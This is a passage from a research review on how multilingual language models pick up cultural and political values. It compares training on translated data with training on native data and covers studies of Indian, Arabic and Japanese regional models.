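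The evidence for that conclusion has several weaknesses. The Dolly model also did worse on the test's control questions, scoring 22 per cent, down from 56 before training, so it may have lost general ability as well as concern for animals. On a different test, it answered only 23 per cent of Hindi prompts in Hindi. If it often replied to the animal questions in English too, part of the apparent spread comes from the switch in language. Most languages had only three to ten questions each.

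Seawell and colleagues also report an effect that they conclude is specific to English. On a broader test of moral reasoning, the Dolly model scored 25.5 points lower than the programming model in English, but the two scored nearly the same once the test included Malay and Hindi. However, the gap on the same 67 English questions was only 2.8 points in the multilingual run, so the effect may not be reliable in English either.

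### Beyond Western languages

Nobody seems to have repeated the manifesto experiment with languages such as Arabic or Swahili. Weeber and colleagues chose five Western languages partly because the experiment's statements concern European politics, and they acknowledge that the results could differ elsewhere. They think languages with little pretraining data are unlikely to differ from English, but the toxicity results suggest the opposite, because English training had less effect on such languages.

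Existing models also seem to differ more between languages when a study includes non-Western ones. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of seven models in 14 languages, found significant variation between languages, even with 11 wordings of each statement. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026) measured average political stance on 62 statements, on a scale where zero is neutral. English scored −1.10, while Amharic scored 1.18 and Northern Sotho, a South African language, scored 1.22. The margins of error for German, French, Spanish and Italian overlapped with the margin for English, but those for Amharic and Northern Sotho did not. The Amharic result could mean that the models express different opinions in Amharic, or that they understand the Amharic statements poorly.

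The differences between English and Chinese scores do not form a clear pattern. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) scored four models on Hofstede's cultural dimensions in both languages. On uncertainty avoidance, Llama's score fell from 0.07 in English to −0.30 in Chinese, while GPT's rose from −0.67 to −0.41. If Chinese prompts simply brought out Chinese values, the two scores should not have moved in opposite directions. The paper suggests that values most plausibly enter during instruction tuning and alignment, but it includes no training experiments to test this.

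Research on hate speech gives a better idea of how far training in one language carries over to others. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) trained detectors in each of 14 languages and tested them on all the others. Detectors trained in English scored 78 on French, 74 on Spanish and 69 on German. Korean, Chinese and Malay generally gave weaker results, both as training and as test languages. Urdu and Hindi transferred well to each other's group, with Urdu-trained detectors scoring 85 on Hindi. Recognising hate speech differs from holding an opinion, but three of the four non-English languages in the manifesto experiment are among those that English training reached most easily, so that experiment may show transfer at its strongest.

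Although English usually supplies the most data, alignment in other languages can also change a model's answers in English. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) applied DPO to a Qwen model using Arabic cultural preference data together with an existing preference set. This combination scored best on cultural questions in English, while the existing set alone had the best Arabic average.

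### Why might a change in English spread?

The usual explanation is that a multilingual model represents the same idea similarly across languages. A model converts text into lists of numbers and transforms them in many layers before it chooses a word. Suppose "The state should own the railways" and its German translation produce nearly the same numbers in the middle layers. If English training makes the model more likely to disagree when those numbers appear, it will also disagree more often with the German sentence.

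These shared representations may also lie closer to English than to other languages, as Wendler and colleagues found in a 2024 study cited by Weeber and colleagues. Because English makes up most of the training data, it could be a kind of first language for the model. Developers sometimes bring the representations of different languages closer together on purpose, and the subtitle of *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) describes the problem this creates as balancing transfer and "cultural erasure".

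The best evidence that languages share representations of values comes from experiments that directly change a model's internal numbers. Xu and colleagues used Chinese data to find patterns associated with China's official values. When they strengthened those patterns while the model was answering, it agreed more with those values in Chinese and in the five other languages they tested, which they interpret as partial sharing between languages. Because the patterns came from Chinese, the result does not show that English has a special position.

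Weeber and colleagues did not look inside their models, and they say their experiments cannot identify how English training changes opinions in other languages. They suggest that English may dominate the other languages, or that all the languages may be so closely connected that training in any of them changes the rest. Training a model on Italian manifestos would help to distinguish these explanations, because if English dominates, Italian training should change the model's opinions in English less than English training changes its opinions in Italian.

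Research on skills favours the second possibility. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models separately in each of eleven languages and found that much of the improvement carried over to other languages. English was often not the best language to train in. For two Qwen models, for example, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. Swahili and Telugu gained less from training in other languages. But opinions may spread differently from skills, so this evidence is only suggestive.

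Another problem for the explanation is that languages represented more like English don't consistently change more, as they should if similar representations cause the spread. Neplenbroek and colleagues tested this for toxicity and found the expected relationship only in Gemma 2 9B and its version without post-training. In Aya Expanse, languages represented more like English changed less. The amount of web text in a language was a better predictor, perhaps because a model needs enough text in a language to connect it to the shared representations at all.

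### What follows for native data

If English training can change a model's answers in another language, then replacing translated data with native data may not be enough to protect local values. Suppose a developer hires Indonesian writers, and one of their demonstrations advises a daughter to consult her siblings about her ageing mother. If the model also trains on many more English demonstrations that tell people to set limits on family obligations, those may influence its answer in Indonesian even though nobody translated them. English examples can easily be the majority, as they are in EuroLLM's post-training data.

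Translation may therefore not be the main way cultural defaults spread, at least to languages with a lot of pretraining text. Native data might have more influence in languages such as Maltese or Swahili, where English training seems to have less effect. But none of these experiments tested native data against English data that taught a different value. Weeber and colleagues trained on English alone, so their results don't show how many native examples would cancel the shift.

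Developers also have a growing incentive to skip translation. *CroCo* (2026) found that a reward model trained only on English preferences could improve a model's answers in most of the languages tested, with no preference data from speakers of those languages. These improvements were in quality, not values. If this method becomes common, an English-trained reward model could shape answers in dozens of languages, and outsiders would have no translated examples to inspect.

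## How does training on translated data differ from training on native data?

Training a model on English data can change its answers in other languages even if nobody translates the data. Developers who want a better Indonesian assistant still add Indonesian data, which can be translated from English or native, meaning originally written in Indonesian. Researchers have compared the two by training one copy of a model on each and asking both copies the same questions. They have tested knowledge, skills and fluency, and the copy trained on native data usually does somewhat better on local subjects. Nobody seems to have tested moral or political answers this way.

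### Translated and native demonstrations

Chen and colleagues compared native and translated training data in 2024 for Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Their native data came from the volunteer-written Aya collection: 3,854 Spanish demonstrations, 423 Russian and 3,944 Chinese. For the translated data, they sampled the same numbers from Aya's English portion and translated them with Google Translate and, separately, with Cohere's Command R model. They then trained eight models that had only been pretrained, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each copy on data in a single language, so the data in one language could not affect the results in another.

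The table shows the average score of the eight models on six tests, with the results for the two translation systems averaged together.

| Test | Origin of the questions | Native data | Translated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| TyDi QA (questions about articles) | Russian | 28.3 | 26.1 |
| C-Eval (school and professional subjects) | Chinese | 52.7 | 51.1 |
| CMMLU (the same, with Chinese culture) | Chinese | 53.6 | 50.9 |
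| XQuAD (finding an answer in a passage) | Translated from English | 25.1 | 17.5 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | Translated from English | 23.1 | 22.7 |
| M-MMLU (academic subjects) | Translated from English | 42.2 | 41.6 |

On all three tests originally written in Russian or Chinese, models trained on native data scored about two points higher than models trained on translated data. On CMMLU, all eight models scored higher when trained on native data.

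Translated and native data gave nearly the same results on the mathematics and academic tests. Many developers rely on tests like these, and one who used only these would conclude that translated data is just as good. The tests may not detect the difference partly because of their content. M-MMLU is an English test that Lai and colleagues translated with ChatGPT, so a model probably gains little on it from having seen the questions that Chinese people ask.

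The largest gap was on XQuAD, which people translated from English, so a test's origin can't fully explain the results. Chen and colleagues point to the form of the task. In XQuAD the model writes an answer, whereas in M-MMLU it only picks an option. The XQuAD answers are all in the passage, so knowing more about Russia or Spain shouldn't help much. The advantage of native data on this test probably comes from the quality or style of the demonstrations and has little to do with culture.

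The results for longer answers are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues gave each model 50 open questions and had a judge model score each answer from 1 to 5, for a maximum total of 250. On questions translated from English, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, models trained on native data averaged 166 and those trained on translations averaged 121. On questions that people had originally asked in Spanish, Russian or Chinese, the averages were 160 for native data and 161 for translations. If native data mainly helped models serve native speakers, the gap should have been larger on the native questions. With a second judge, Cohere's Command R+, the scores hardly differed on either set. Chen and colleagues note that the judge models may also have been trained on translated data.

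They also report that the gap tended to be wider for stronger models, which would make it more important today. But they measured a model's strength by its score after training on native data, and calculated the gap by subtracting its score after training on translations from that same score. A native score that is high by chance therefore raises both figures, so part of the relationship may come from how the gap was calculated.

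### Unfamiliar content or clumsy translation?

Translated data can be worse because it deals with other people's concerns or because the translation damages the text. Chen and colleagues separated these explanations by translating native demonstrations into English and back. For example, an Indonesian demonstration about three siblings who share the care of their mother might be clumsier after this process, but its subject would be the same.

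On CMMLU, the five largest models with reported results averaged 59.4 after training on native Chinese data. When the same data was translated into English and back, they averaged 58.1 with Command R as the translator and 58.6 with Google Translate. With data that began in English, the averages were 56.5 and 56.2. Content therefore accounted for about half of the gap between native data and data that began in English with Command R, and about three quarters with Google Translate. The Russian results were less clear. With Command R, three of the five models did worse after training on the round-trip data than on data that began in English, but the Russian set had only 423 demonstrations.

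Chen and colleagues conclude that missing local knowledge may do more harm than translation errors. The 3,944 demonstrations probably taught the models little about China that they hadn't already met in pretraining, but they may have given the models practice in using what they already knew. The Chinese and English sets also came from different volunteers, so one set may have been better than the other.

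This finding fits Skórski's evidence that translation mostly preserves moral content. If translation preserves meaning well enough, the choice of questions and answers matters more, and better translation software won't change that choice. However, CMMLU tests knowledge, so the round-trip experiment can't show whether the models trained on native Chinese data also gave advice that Chinese people would prefer.

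Chen and colleagues also tried to close the gap by cutting the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, to a hundredth of its original value. The larger models then scored almost the same on CMMLU with native and translated data. In some cases the gap closed only because the models had learned less. On the Russian test, the largest Qwen model's score with native data fell from 34.4 to 24.8, level with the copies trained on translations. For Llama 2 and the larger Gemma model, the gap closed while scores rose.

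Training on eight languages at once didn't help with open-ended questions. The largest Qwen model scored 210 when trained on native data and between 141 and 146 when trained on translations. As before, GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to translated questions.

### Skills with one right answer

Developers have good reason to use translations for skills that don't depend on the society. Dhaliwal and colleagues trained five models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on school mathematics and on writing the exact command that makes another program do something, such as retrieve a device's details. For each task, they used translations of the same problems, so every language had equivalent examples.

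Adding data translated into one other language to the English data raised typical accuracy in that language by 8.4 points in mathematics and 9.3 points in writing commands. Accuracy also rose by 1.6 and 3.4 points, respectively, in languages absent from both sets, and by 3.4 and 0.9 points in English.

Dhaliwal and colleagues didn't train any models on native data, so their results show that translated examples are better than none but not whether they are as good as native ones. Chen and colleagues' MGSM results suggest that the difference is small for mathematics, but translation may not work as well for family advice.

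### Pretraining on translated web text

Translation has a larger and more visible effect in pretraining, where the model trains on far more text. For *MultiSynt/MT*, researchers translated about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. They then trained models of about two billion parameters from scratch, some on the translations and some on native web text. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

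In Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations did better on standard tests than the models trained on native data. They matched the native models' final score after only 28 billion tokens and finished about 15 per cent ahead.

The researchers warn against crediting translation for this gain. Their English source had passed a strict quality filter, and the native text came from a different collection with its own filter, so better source text could explain the whole gain. Many of the tests were also originally in English. When the researchers compared test questions with training documents by meaning, most tests had more translated documents than native ones among their closest matches. A model trained on translations may do well on such tests partly because the translations and the tests both cover subjects English speakers write about.

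A set of tests that people created for Norwegian gave different results. Researchers used it to compare two models trained on native Norwegian text with two trained on translations. The native models were better at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quizzes from NRK, the national broadcaster. They led on both tests throughout training, in both of Norway's written standards, Bokmål and Nynorsk. They also led on the average of all 33 Norwegian tasks. On Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and science, the models trained on translations moved ahead later in training. Translated data can therefore score better or worse than native data, depending on whether the test was originally Norwegian or English.

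These results match earlier work on Basque. *BertaQA* (2024) reports that further pretraining on Basque text substantially improved models' knowledge of Basque culture, even when the questions were in English. English web text contains little about Basque or Norwegian life, so models evidently have to learn about it from other sources.

The evidence on fluency is mixed. *MultiSynt/MT* used a judge model, DeepSeek V3.1, to compare how the models continued 100 sentence openings in each of five languages. The models trained on translations did at least as well as those trained on native data. The judge's rankings also matched the quality of the translation systems used to produce the training data, a difference the multiple-choice tests did not show. But when people compared the texts without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred the models trained on native data in five of six languages,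 all except Bokmål. The paper calls these human results preliminary because some languages had as few as 20 judgements.

### Answers that should differ by country

The study closest to the worry about homogenization is *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, in which Han, Agrawal and Briakou asked whether making a model more consistent across languages makes it worse at answering local questions. Their example is the emergency number, which depends on the country. They use the term cultural erasure for the loss of differences a model should keep, as when it always answers 911.

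The researchers started with a version of Google's Gemma 12B that had only gone through pretraining. They took 6,000 English prompts and answers from OpenAssistant, a collection that people wrote, and used Google Translate to put them into Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. They trained copies of the model on all seven languages and measured the change in two scores:

- Transfer is the change in accuracy on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, where the right answer is the same in every language.
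- Localization is the change in accuracy on BLEnD, the test of everyday knowledge about different countries. The researchers removed place names such as "in Greece" from the questions, so the model had to infer the country from the language.

If a training method raises transfer and lowers localization, the model has become better at what everyone shares and worse at what differs.

Han and colleagues tested several methods. The simplest was to train on the translated demonstrations in the usual way. Another was a variant of DPO that paired the same translations with their English versions and treated the answer in the prompt's language as better. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six languages.

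| Gemma 12B | Shared knowledge (Global MMLU) | Local knowledge (BLEnD) | Local knowledge after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 58.9 | 47.6 | 55.4 |
| Trained on translated demonstrations | 59.7 | 46.9 | 54.4 |
| Trained on translated preference pairs | 60.8 | 44.3 | 50.9 |

Ordinary training on translations raised scores on shared knowledge by 0.9 points and lowered scores on local knowledge by 0.7, the smallest loss of the three methods. The preference method raised shared knowledge by 1.9 points and lowered local knowledge by 3.4. The third method, which also trained the model to represent a sentence and its translation similarly, gained 2.3 and lost 2.7.

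The losses varied widely by language. With the preference method, accuracy on local questions fell by 7.2 points in Arabic but only 0.7 in Chinese. The researchers counted the Algerian answer as correct for Arabic and the answer from Spain as correct for Spanish. A model that gave the Egyptian answer to an Arabic question would therefore be marked wrong, although few people would call that answer Westernized.

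A more direct measure of English influence comes from the BLEnD questions, about 40 per cent of which offered an answer associated with the United States or Britain. When these questions were in a language other than English, the models chose that answer more often as training went on, under all three methods.

### Recovering local knowledge

Han and colleagues also tested whether the models had lost the local knowledge or had only stopped using it. They used steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activations while it answers. To calculate the adjustment, they compared the activations for questions that named a place with those for the same questions without the place, and averaged the differences. They added this average at the 28th of the model's 48 layers as it answered new questions, to push it towards treating each one as a question about a particular place. At the 20th layer,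 they added another adjustment, calculated from pairs of English and translated questions, to support shared knowledge.

Steering raised the local score by 7.5 points for the model trained on translated demonstrations and by 6.7 points for the one trained on preference pairs. Both ended up above the original model's unsteered score and kept their gains in shared knowledge. The models therefore still had much of the local knowledge but weren't using it without steering.

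However, the same steering raised the original model's score by 7.8 points, and the gaps between the models didn't close. The model trained on demonstrations went from 0.7 to 1.1 points behind the original, and the model trained on preference pairs went from 3.4 to 4.5 points behind. Han and colleagues conclude that training had permanently destroyed some cultural knowledge, but their result supports only the narrower claim that this kind of steering couldn't recover it. They also calculated the adjustment from BLEnD questions and tested it on other BLEnD questions, so it may work less well on other kinds of questions.

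### Did translation cause the loss?

The experiment can't prove that translated data erases culture, mainly because it didn't include a copy of the model trained on native data. The researchers instead compared each trained model with one that had received no post-training. On Korean questions, for example, the model trained on translated demonstrations scored 1.5 points lower. If a copy trained on conversations first written in Korean had lost just as much, the cause would be post-training in general. The small loss from ordinary demonstrations makes this a serious possibility.

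The larger loss from the preference method is also hard to attribute to English content. The better and worse answers in each pair said the same thing in different languages, so the pairs didn't favor any advice or custom over another. The method might blur the boundaries between languages, as Han and colleagues suspect. But the researchers also used a learning rate ten times higher for this method, and for the one that aligns internal representations, than for ordinary demonstrations. Chen and colleagues found that changing the learning rate alone could create or remove a gap on some tests. A comparison at equal learning rates would show how much of the extra loss comes from the method.

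The experiment shows that making a model more consistent across languages can reduce its local knowledge. It doesn't show whether moral and political defaults suffer in the same way, because BLEnD measures knowledge, not values. It also doesn't test the effect of a teacher model's biases, which are more consistent than those of human writers, because people wrote the OpenAssistant data.

### The missing test of values

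To answer this question, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on translated preference data and another on native preference data, then compare their answers to moral or political questions. No published experiment seems to have done this, although several come close.

Weeber and colleagues measured political answers in their manifesto experiment, but they trained only on English data. Choenni and colleagues measured values after training on human translations of the same sentences in four languages. Keeping the content the same isolates the effect of the language, but this design leaves out text originally written in those languages, and the sentences weren't alignment data. For comparison, Choenni and colleagues trained on English news articles from the left-leaning *New Yorker*, the right-leaning Fox News and the news agency Reuters, which they had picked as neutral. Reuters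 tended to change the most survey answers of the three, so the number of changed answers is a poor guide to how strongly a text expresses values.

The results on knowledge can't replace the missing test, because the same method may affect knowledge and values differently. In Han and colleagues' study, the preference method did the most damage to local knowledge. But *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked models' stances on contested topics through post-training, found that training on demonstrations set the stances and that three preference methods, applied to two popular English datasets, barely changed them afterwards. If this holds across languages, translated demonstrations matter more for values than translated preference pairs.

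The manifesto experiment showed that preference pairs can change a model's opinions when the two answers take opposite sides. Ordinary preference data probably contains few such pairs. The cultural effect of a translated set depends on how often its better and worse answers differ in the values they express, and not just in clarity or accuracy.

An English-only experiment gives some idea of what might happen when developers mix native and translated data that disagree. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. They built eleven versions of the training data, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in ten-point steps, and trained three models on each version.

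When the models answered directly, they exaggerated the imbalance in their training data. If one group supplied 70 per cent of the training answers, the models agreed with that group in more than 70 per cent of the cases where they agreed with either group. This happened on questions that the training data had covered in different words. On other questions, the models favoured the same group, but less strongly. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, the exaggeration mostly disappeared, though their answers still reflected the mix of training answers.

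If national differences behave like party differences, adding a minority of native examples could have less effect than their share suggests. Suppose Indonesians wrote 30 per cent of the family advice in an Indonesian training set, the rest was translated from English, and the two conflict. The model might then give the Indonesian advice in fewer than 30 per cent of its answers. Nobody has tested this with translated data.

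Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse a slant that a model had learned. A second round of demonstrations with an even mix of both groups' answers brought the model back to the middle. DPO on an even mix changed the model little, and a strongly slanted model needed preference pairs that clearly favoured the other side. A common plan is to train on cheap translated demonstrations and then add a smaller set of native preferences. These results suggest that the native preferences might not reverse what the demonstrations taught, at least where the two directly conflict.

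A lack of suitable data is one obstacle to running the missing experiment. *CAPO* (2025), a study of multilingual preference training, notes that the earlier projects it cites had not publicly released their multilingual preference sets. It instead used translations that people had corrected, treating the corrected version as the better answer and the raw machine translation as the worse one. These pairs record which text is more accurate and fluent, but a model can't learn values from them because both versions are meant to say the same thing.

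Human preference data from several countries exists, but it doesn't always fit this purpose. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected comparisons of model answers from people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Its 1,146 ready-made prompts were written in English and professionally translated into the other languages. Participants could also write their own prompts, but were told to avoid politics, human rights and several other sensitive subjects, where differences in values would be easiest to see. Some smaller sets, such as *CARE* (2025), contain preferences from native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese.

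Researchers could partly measure the difference with UniMoral, a set of moral questions that people judged in their own languages. They could give the questions to a model trained on translations and to one trained on native data, and compare how closely each matches the local judgements. They would also have to check how well each model understands the language, because a closer match may reflect better comprehension as much as shared values. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested several models on UniMoral, the models matched people best in English, even though the judgements in every other language came from its own speakers.

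## Do models built for one country reflect that country's values?

Models built for a single country offer a rough real-world test of whether local training gives a model local values. Their developers want them to suit local users, and researchers can compare them with the global models they started from. Sarvam AI's documentation page *Sarvam-M (Legacy)* describes its Indian model as "authentically trained on Indian languages & cultural contexts". If such training works, Indian models should answer more like Indians than global models do.

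*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six Indian and six global models and found that the Indian models mostly did not reflect Indian values. The Indian models were Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2, Nanda, AryaBhatta, Airavata and Gajendra, which have between 7 and 24 billion parameters. The global models were GPT-4o, Mistral 3.1, Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Aya. The researchers asked their questions in English, then repeated them with an instruction to answer as an average Indian, and again in Hindi.

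### Closer to India than an American?

In the first test of values, Agarwal and colleagues placed each model on a two-dimensional map based on ten World Values Survey questions, such as how important God is in the respondent's life. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. A country's position is the average of its people's answers.

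With plain English prompts, all six Indian models were further from India than the United States was, so the average American's answers would be a better guide to the average Indian's position than any of the models' answers. The models did not necessarily answer like Americans, because a model can be far from India in any direction. AryaBhatta was about as traditional as India but closer to Western societies on self-expression, and Gajendra was the reverse.

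Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20 per cent closer to India, but the Indian models only 6 per cent closer. Asking the questions in Hindi moved the Indian models 18 per cent closer, but the researchers attribute this to a shift towards the United States that also happened to bring them nearer to India.

The second test used 94 questions from Pew surveys on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, the researchers measured how similar the model's spread of answers was to each country's, where 1 means identical and 0 means no overlap. They then calculated

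lean = (similarity to Indians − similarity to Americans) / (1 − similarity between Indians and Americans)

A lean of −1 is fully American and +1 is fully Indian. If the two populations have a similarity of 0.5 on a question, and a model scores 0.40 with Indians and 0.55 with Americans, its lean is −0.15 / 0.5, or −0.3.

All the global models that could be tested this way leaned towards Americans. GPT-4o could not be tested because it doesn't expose the probabilities the method needs. Three of the six Indian models, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda, also leaned towards Americans, with an average lean of −0.22 for Sarvam-M. The other three were close to neutral. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 30 per cent of Indians chose "very good" and 17 per cent "very bad", compared with 4 and 63 per cent of Americans. Sarvam-M gave "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, higher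 than even the American share.

On the map, the average American is closer to Indians than the Indian models are, but this mostly isn't true for these opinion questions. The average similarity between Indians and Americans was 0.48, and four of the six Indian models were more similar to Indians than that, from Nanda at 0.54 to Gajendra at 0.61. Only Sarvam-M (0.44) and Krutrim-2 (0.35) were less similar. But a fairly high similarity doesn't necessarily mean that a model reflects Indian views. Airavata and Gajendra were about equally similar to both populations, which would also happen if a model had no clear opinion and spread its answers evenly.

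### Customs and etiquette

Agarwal and colleagues also tested knowledge of customs, using multiple-choice questions from CulturalBench, 46 of them about India and 20 about the United States. Every model did better on the American questions. Sarvam-M, for example, answered 79 per cent of the Indian questions correctly and 87 per cent of the American ones. The two sets may not be equally hard, so comparing each Indian model with the global model it came from is more informative.

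On NormAd, the Indian models classified only 38.6 per cent of the Indian scenes correctly when given the country but no other hint. Random guessing would get 33 per cent right. In one scene, a guest at a friend's house in India passes the salt with her left hand. Sarvam-M labelled this acceptable, while Mistral 3.1, the model it was built from, correctly labelled it unacceptable.

Small differences on these tests mean little. One CulturalBench question is worth 2.2 points, so Sarvam-M's two-point drop from Mistral's score amounts to about one question. The researchers report the drop as statistically significant, but they asked each question 120 times, which doesn't increase the number of different questions. The drop on NormAd, from 61 per cent for Mistral to 35 for Sarvam-M, is harder to dismiss.

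### Writing with an Indian assistant

To see whether these gaps affect ordinary use, Agarwal and colleagues asked 115 Indians to write four short pieces each: essays on a favourite festival, food and public figure, and an email asking a boss for time off. Of these, 24 wrote without help, 36 received suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and 29 received them from Sarvam-M. The other 26 also received suggestions from Sarvam-M, but the researchers had told the model that it was helping an Indian.

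The researchers then measured how closely each assisted piece resembled the unaided ones on the same subject. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with the instructed version. Pieces written with the Indian model were slightly closer to how Indians write on their own, but the gain of 0.016 is small compared with the typical spread of 0.09 between pieces.

Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were non-Indian 92 per cent of the time. They included pizza, sushi, Oprah Winfrey and Malala Yousafzai, so "non-Indian" doesn't always mean Western. For festivals it usually suggested Diwali, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas. When one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on the Fourth of July.

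Telling Sarvam-M that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but it still described them in phrases such as "spices that tell a story", which read as if written for a tourist. The study didn't include requests for advice or opinions, so it provides little evidence about the model's values.

### What the Indian models learned from

Airavata's developers documented their data best. *Airavata* (Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2024) lists 152,457 Hindi demonstrations. About 91 per cent are machine translations of English data, including Dolly, conversations with chatbots, and the preferred answers from one of Anthropic's preference datasets. Another 7,577 combine prompts from contributors with translated answers from Llama 2 70B. Only the remaining 6,055, Hindi articles from the how-to site wikiHow, didn't go through the team's translation software.

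Gala and colleagues checked the Hindi translations by translating them back into English, as Bactrian-X's developers did, and dropped those that matched the original English poorly. This removed a quarter of the chatbot conversations, and would also have removed any advice adapted for India.

In a small test with 50 prompts, raters found Airavata's Hindi more natural than GPT-4's, although its content was worse. One sample answer, on why Indians consider it moral to touch their elders' feet, gives a sensible account of respect for experience but opens with the Hindi for "Hmm, that's an interesting question!", a manner familiar from English-speaking chatbots. Gala and colleagues warn that the model's grasp of cultural nuance may be limited.

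Other Indian developers relied on translation too. In *Nanda Family* (2026), Singh, Banerjee and colleagues machine-translated about 22,000 English instructions for the Nanda models and checked them by hand. They produced versions in formal Hindi and in the casual mix of Hindi and English that people use in messages, which adapts the style but not the content. They also wrote safety examples specific to Hindi-speaking regions. According to NVIDIA, which hosts Sarvam-M, about a third of the model's training samples were in Indian languages. Its developers translated 30 per cent of the prompts on code, mathematics and reasoning and half of the other prompts. *Decoding the Diversity* (2024), a review of Indian language models, describes a Tamil model whose developers translated Alpaca and part of another English dataset.

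Agarwal and colleagues report that Gajendra's developers also used translated data, and that Krutrim-2 seems to be the only one of the six models pretrained from scratch. They don't say what data AryaBhatta was tuned on.

The table shows this alongside the test results, with the global model's score before the arrow. The opinion column gives similarity to Indians minus similarity to Americans, so a negative number means the model is closer to Americans. Agarwal and colleagues didn't test the exact model Nanda came from.

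| Indian model (starting point) | Tuning data in Indian languages | Opinions | Indian customs | Indian etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airavata (Llama 2) | 91% translated | −0.04 → −0.01 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
| Gajendra (Llama 2) | Translated | −0.04 → 0.00 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |
| Sarvam-M (Mistral 3.1) | Many translated prompts | −0.10 → −0.11 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |
| AryaBhatta (Gemma) | Not specified | −0.11 → +0.02 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
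| Nanda (Llama 3) | Mostly translated | −0.07 | 61% | 36% |
| Krutrim-2 (apparently none) | Not specified | −0.11 | 73% | 50% |

No model in the table has mainly native tuning data, so the comparison can't show whether native data would have done better. The results also don't vary consistently with the type of data. Krutrim-2, apparently trained from scratch, leans towards Americans as much as Sarvam-M does, while Airavata and Gajendra, which were tuned on translated data, lean towards them less than Llama 2 does.

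Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that no model leaned clearly towards India. Their figures also show that, of the four models whose starting points were tested, three moved away from American opinion. This could be a partial success, but the three may only have become less decisive, since they also scored close to chance on Indian etiquette. AceGPT, the Arabic model, likewise moved away from Americans much more than it moved towards Egyptians.

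### Western content in Arabic text

Arabic models had shown a similar problem earlier. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023) collected 628 sentences from Arabic social media and removed one word or phrase from each, such as a food, a person's name or a place of worship. They tested whether 16 models gave a higher probability to Arab or Western replacements. The title refers to models that suggested alcoholic drinks after a prompt mentioning Islamic prayer.

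Each Arab item is paired with each Western one, and the score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the Western item. In 250 of the sentences the context was clearly Arab, as in one about the writer's Arab cooking, so a good model should score close to 0. On these, most models scored between 40 and 60, about the same as on neutral sentences.

Naous and colleagues call this a noticeable preference for Western items. But a model with no preference would score 50, so the clearest failure is that the models hardly took the Arab context into account. Showing them a few Arab examples beforehand lowered most scores.

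Models trained only on Arabic text also showed Western bias, though multilingual models mostly showed more. Several of the Arabic-only models, such as AraBERT, predict missing words and aren't assistants, so translated alignment data can't explain their scores. To look for a cause in the pretraining text, Naous and colleagues trained simple models that only count which words follow which on six Arabic collections. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the most Western scores, followed by those trained on international news and general web text. Those trained on local news and Twitter had the least Western scores. The researchers note that many Arabic Wikipedia articles cover Western subjects and that much web text is machine-translated.

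Native-language text can therefore carry foreign content before anyone adds alignment data. The evidence concerns names, foods and places, not values.

### Japanese models that did better

Some regional models have clearly gained local knowledge. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) studied global models that developers had continued pretraining on Japanese text. The table averages the scores on the paper's three tests of Japanese culture.

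| Japanese model (starting point) | Japanese tokens added | Average score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Swallow 8B (Llama 3.1) | 210 billion | 43 → 70 |
| ABEJA 32B (Qwen2.5) | 70 billion | 54 → 68 |
| ELYZA 32B (Qwen2.5) | 20 billion | 54 → 62 |
| Bakeneko 32B (Qwen2.5) | 18 billion | 56 → 56 |

Sarashina 3B, a small model pretrained from scratch on data with a large share of Japanese text, averaged 67, well above the 32-billion-parameter Qwen models before their Japanese training.

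Takase and Honda estimated how much computation went into training each model on Japanese by multiplying the model's size by the number of Japanese tokens in its training. Each doubling of that figure added roughly the same number of points to the model's cultural score. Skills such as mathematics depended instead on the total training in all languages. Takase and Honda conclude that starting from a global model saves no computation over starting from scratch when the aim is local knowledge, because only training in the local language counts.

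Training in a country's own language is usually scarce. To estimate the mix of languages in a model's pretraining text, Takase and Honda had it generate 100,000 passages from a blank start and identified the language of each. Llama 3.1's output was 92 per cent English, although English makes up only about 43 per cent of the web text they sampled. Hindi is one of the languages outside the web's ten most common, which together make up the remaining 1.7 per cent.

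The relationship is loose, explaining just over half of the variation in scores, and covers only Japanese models with up to 32 billion parameters. It also doesn't fit Nanda very well. Singh and colleagues trained Nanda on 65 billion Hindi tokens, nearly as many as ABEJA had in Japanese, and report leading results on their own tests of cultural knowledge. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that Nanda answered 61 per cent of the Indian questions correctly, against 73 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of its starting point. Asking in Hindi narrowed the gap to 54 against 58 per cent.

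### Why local training changed so little

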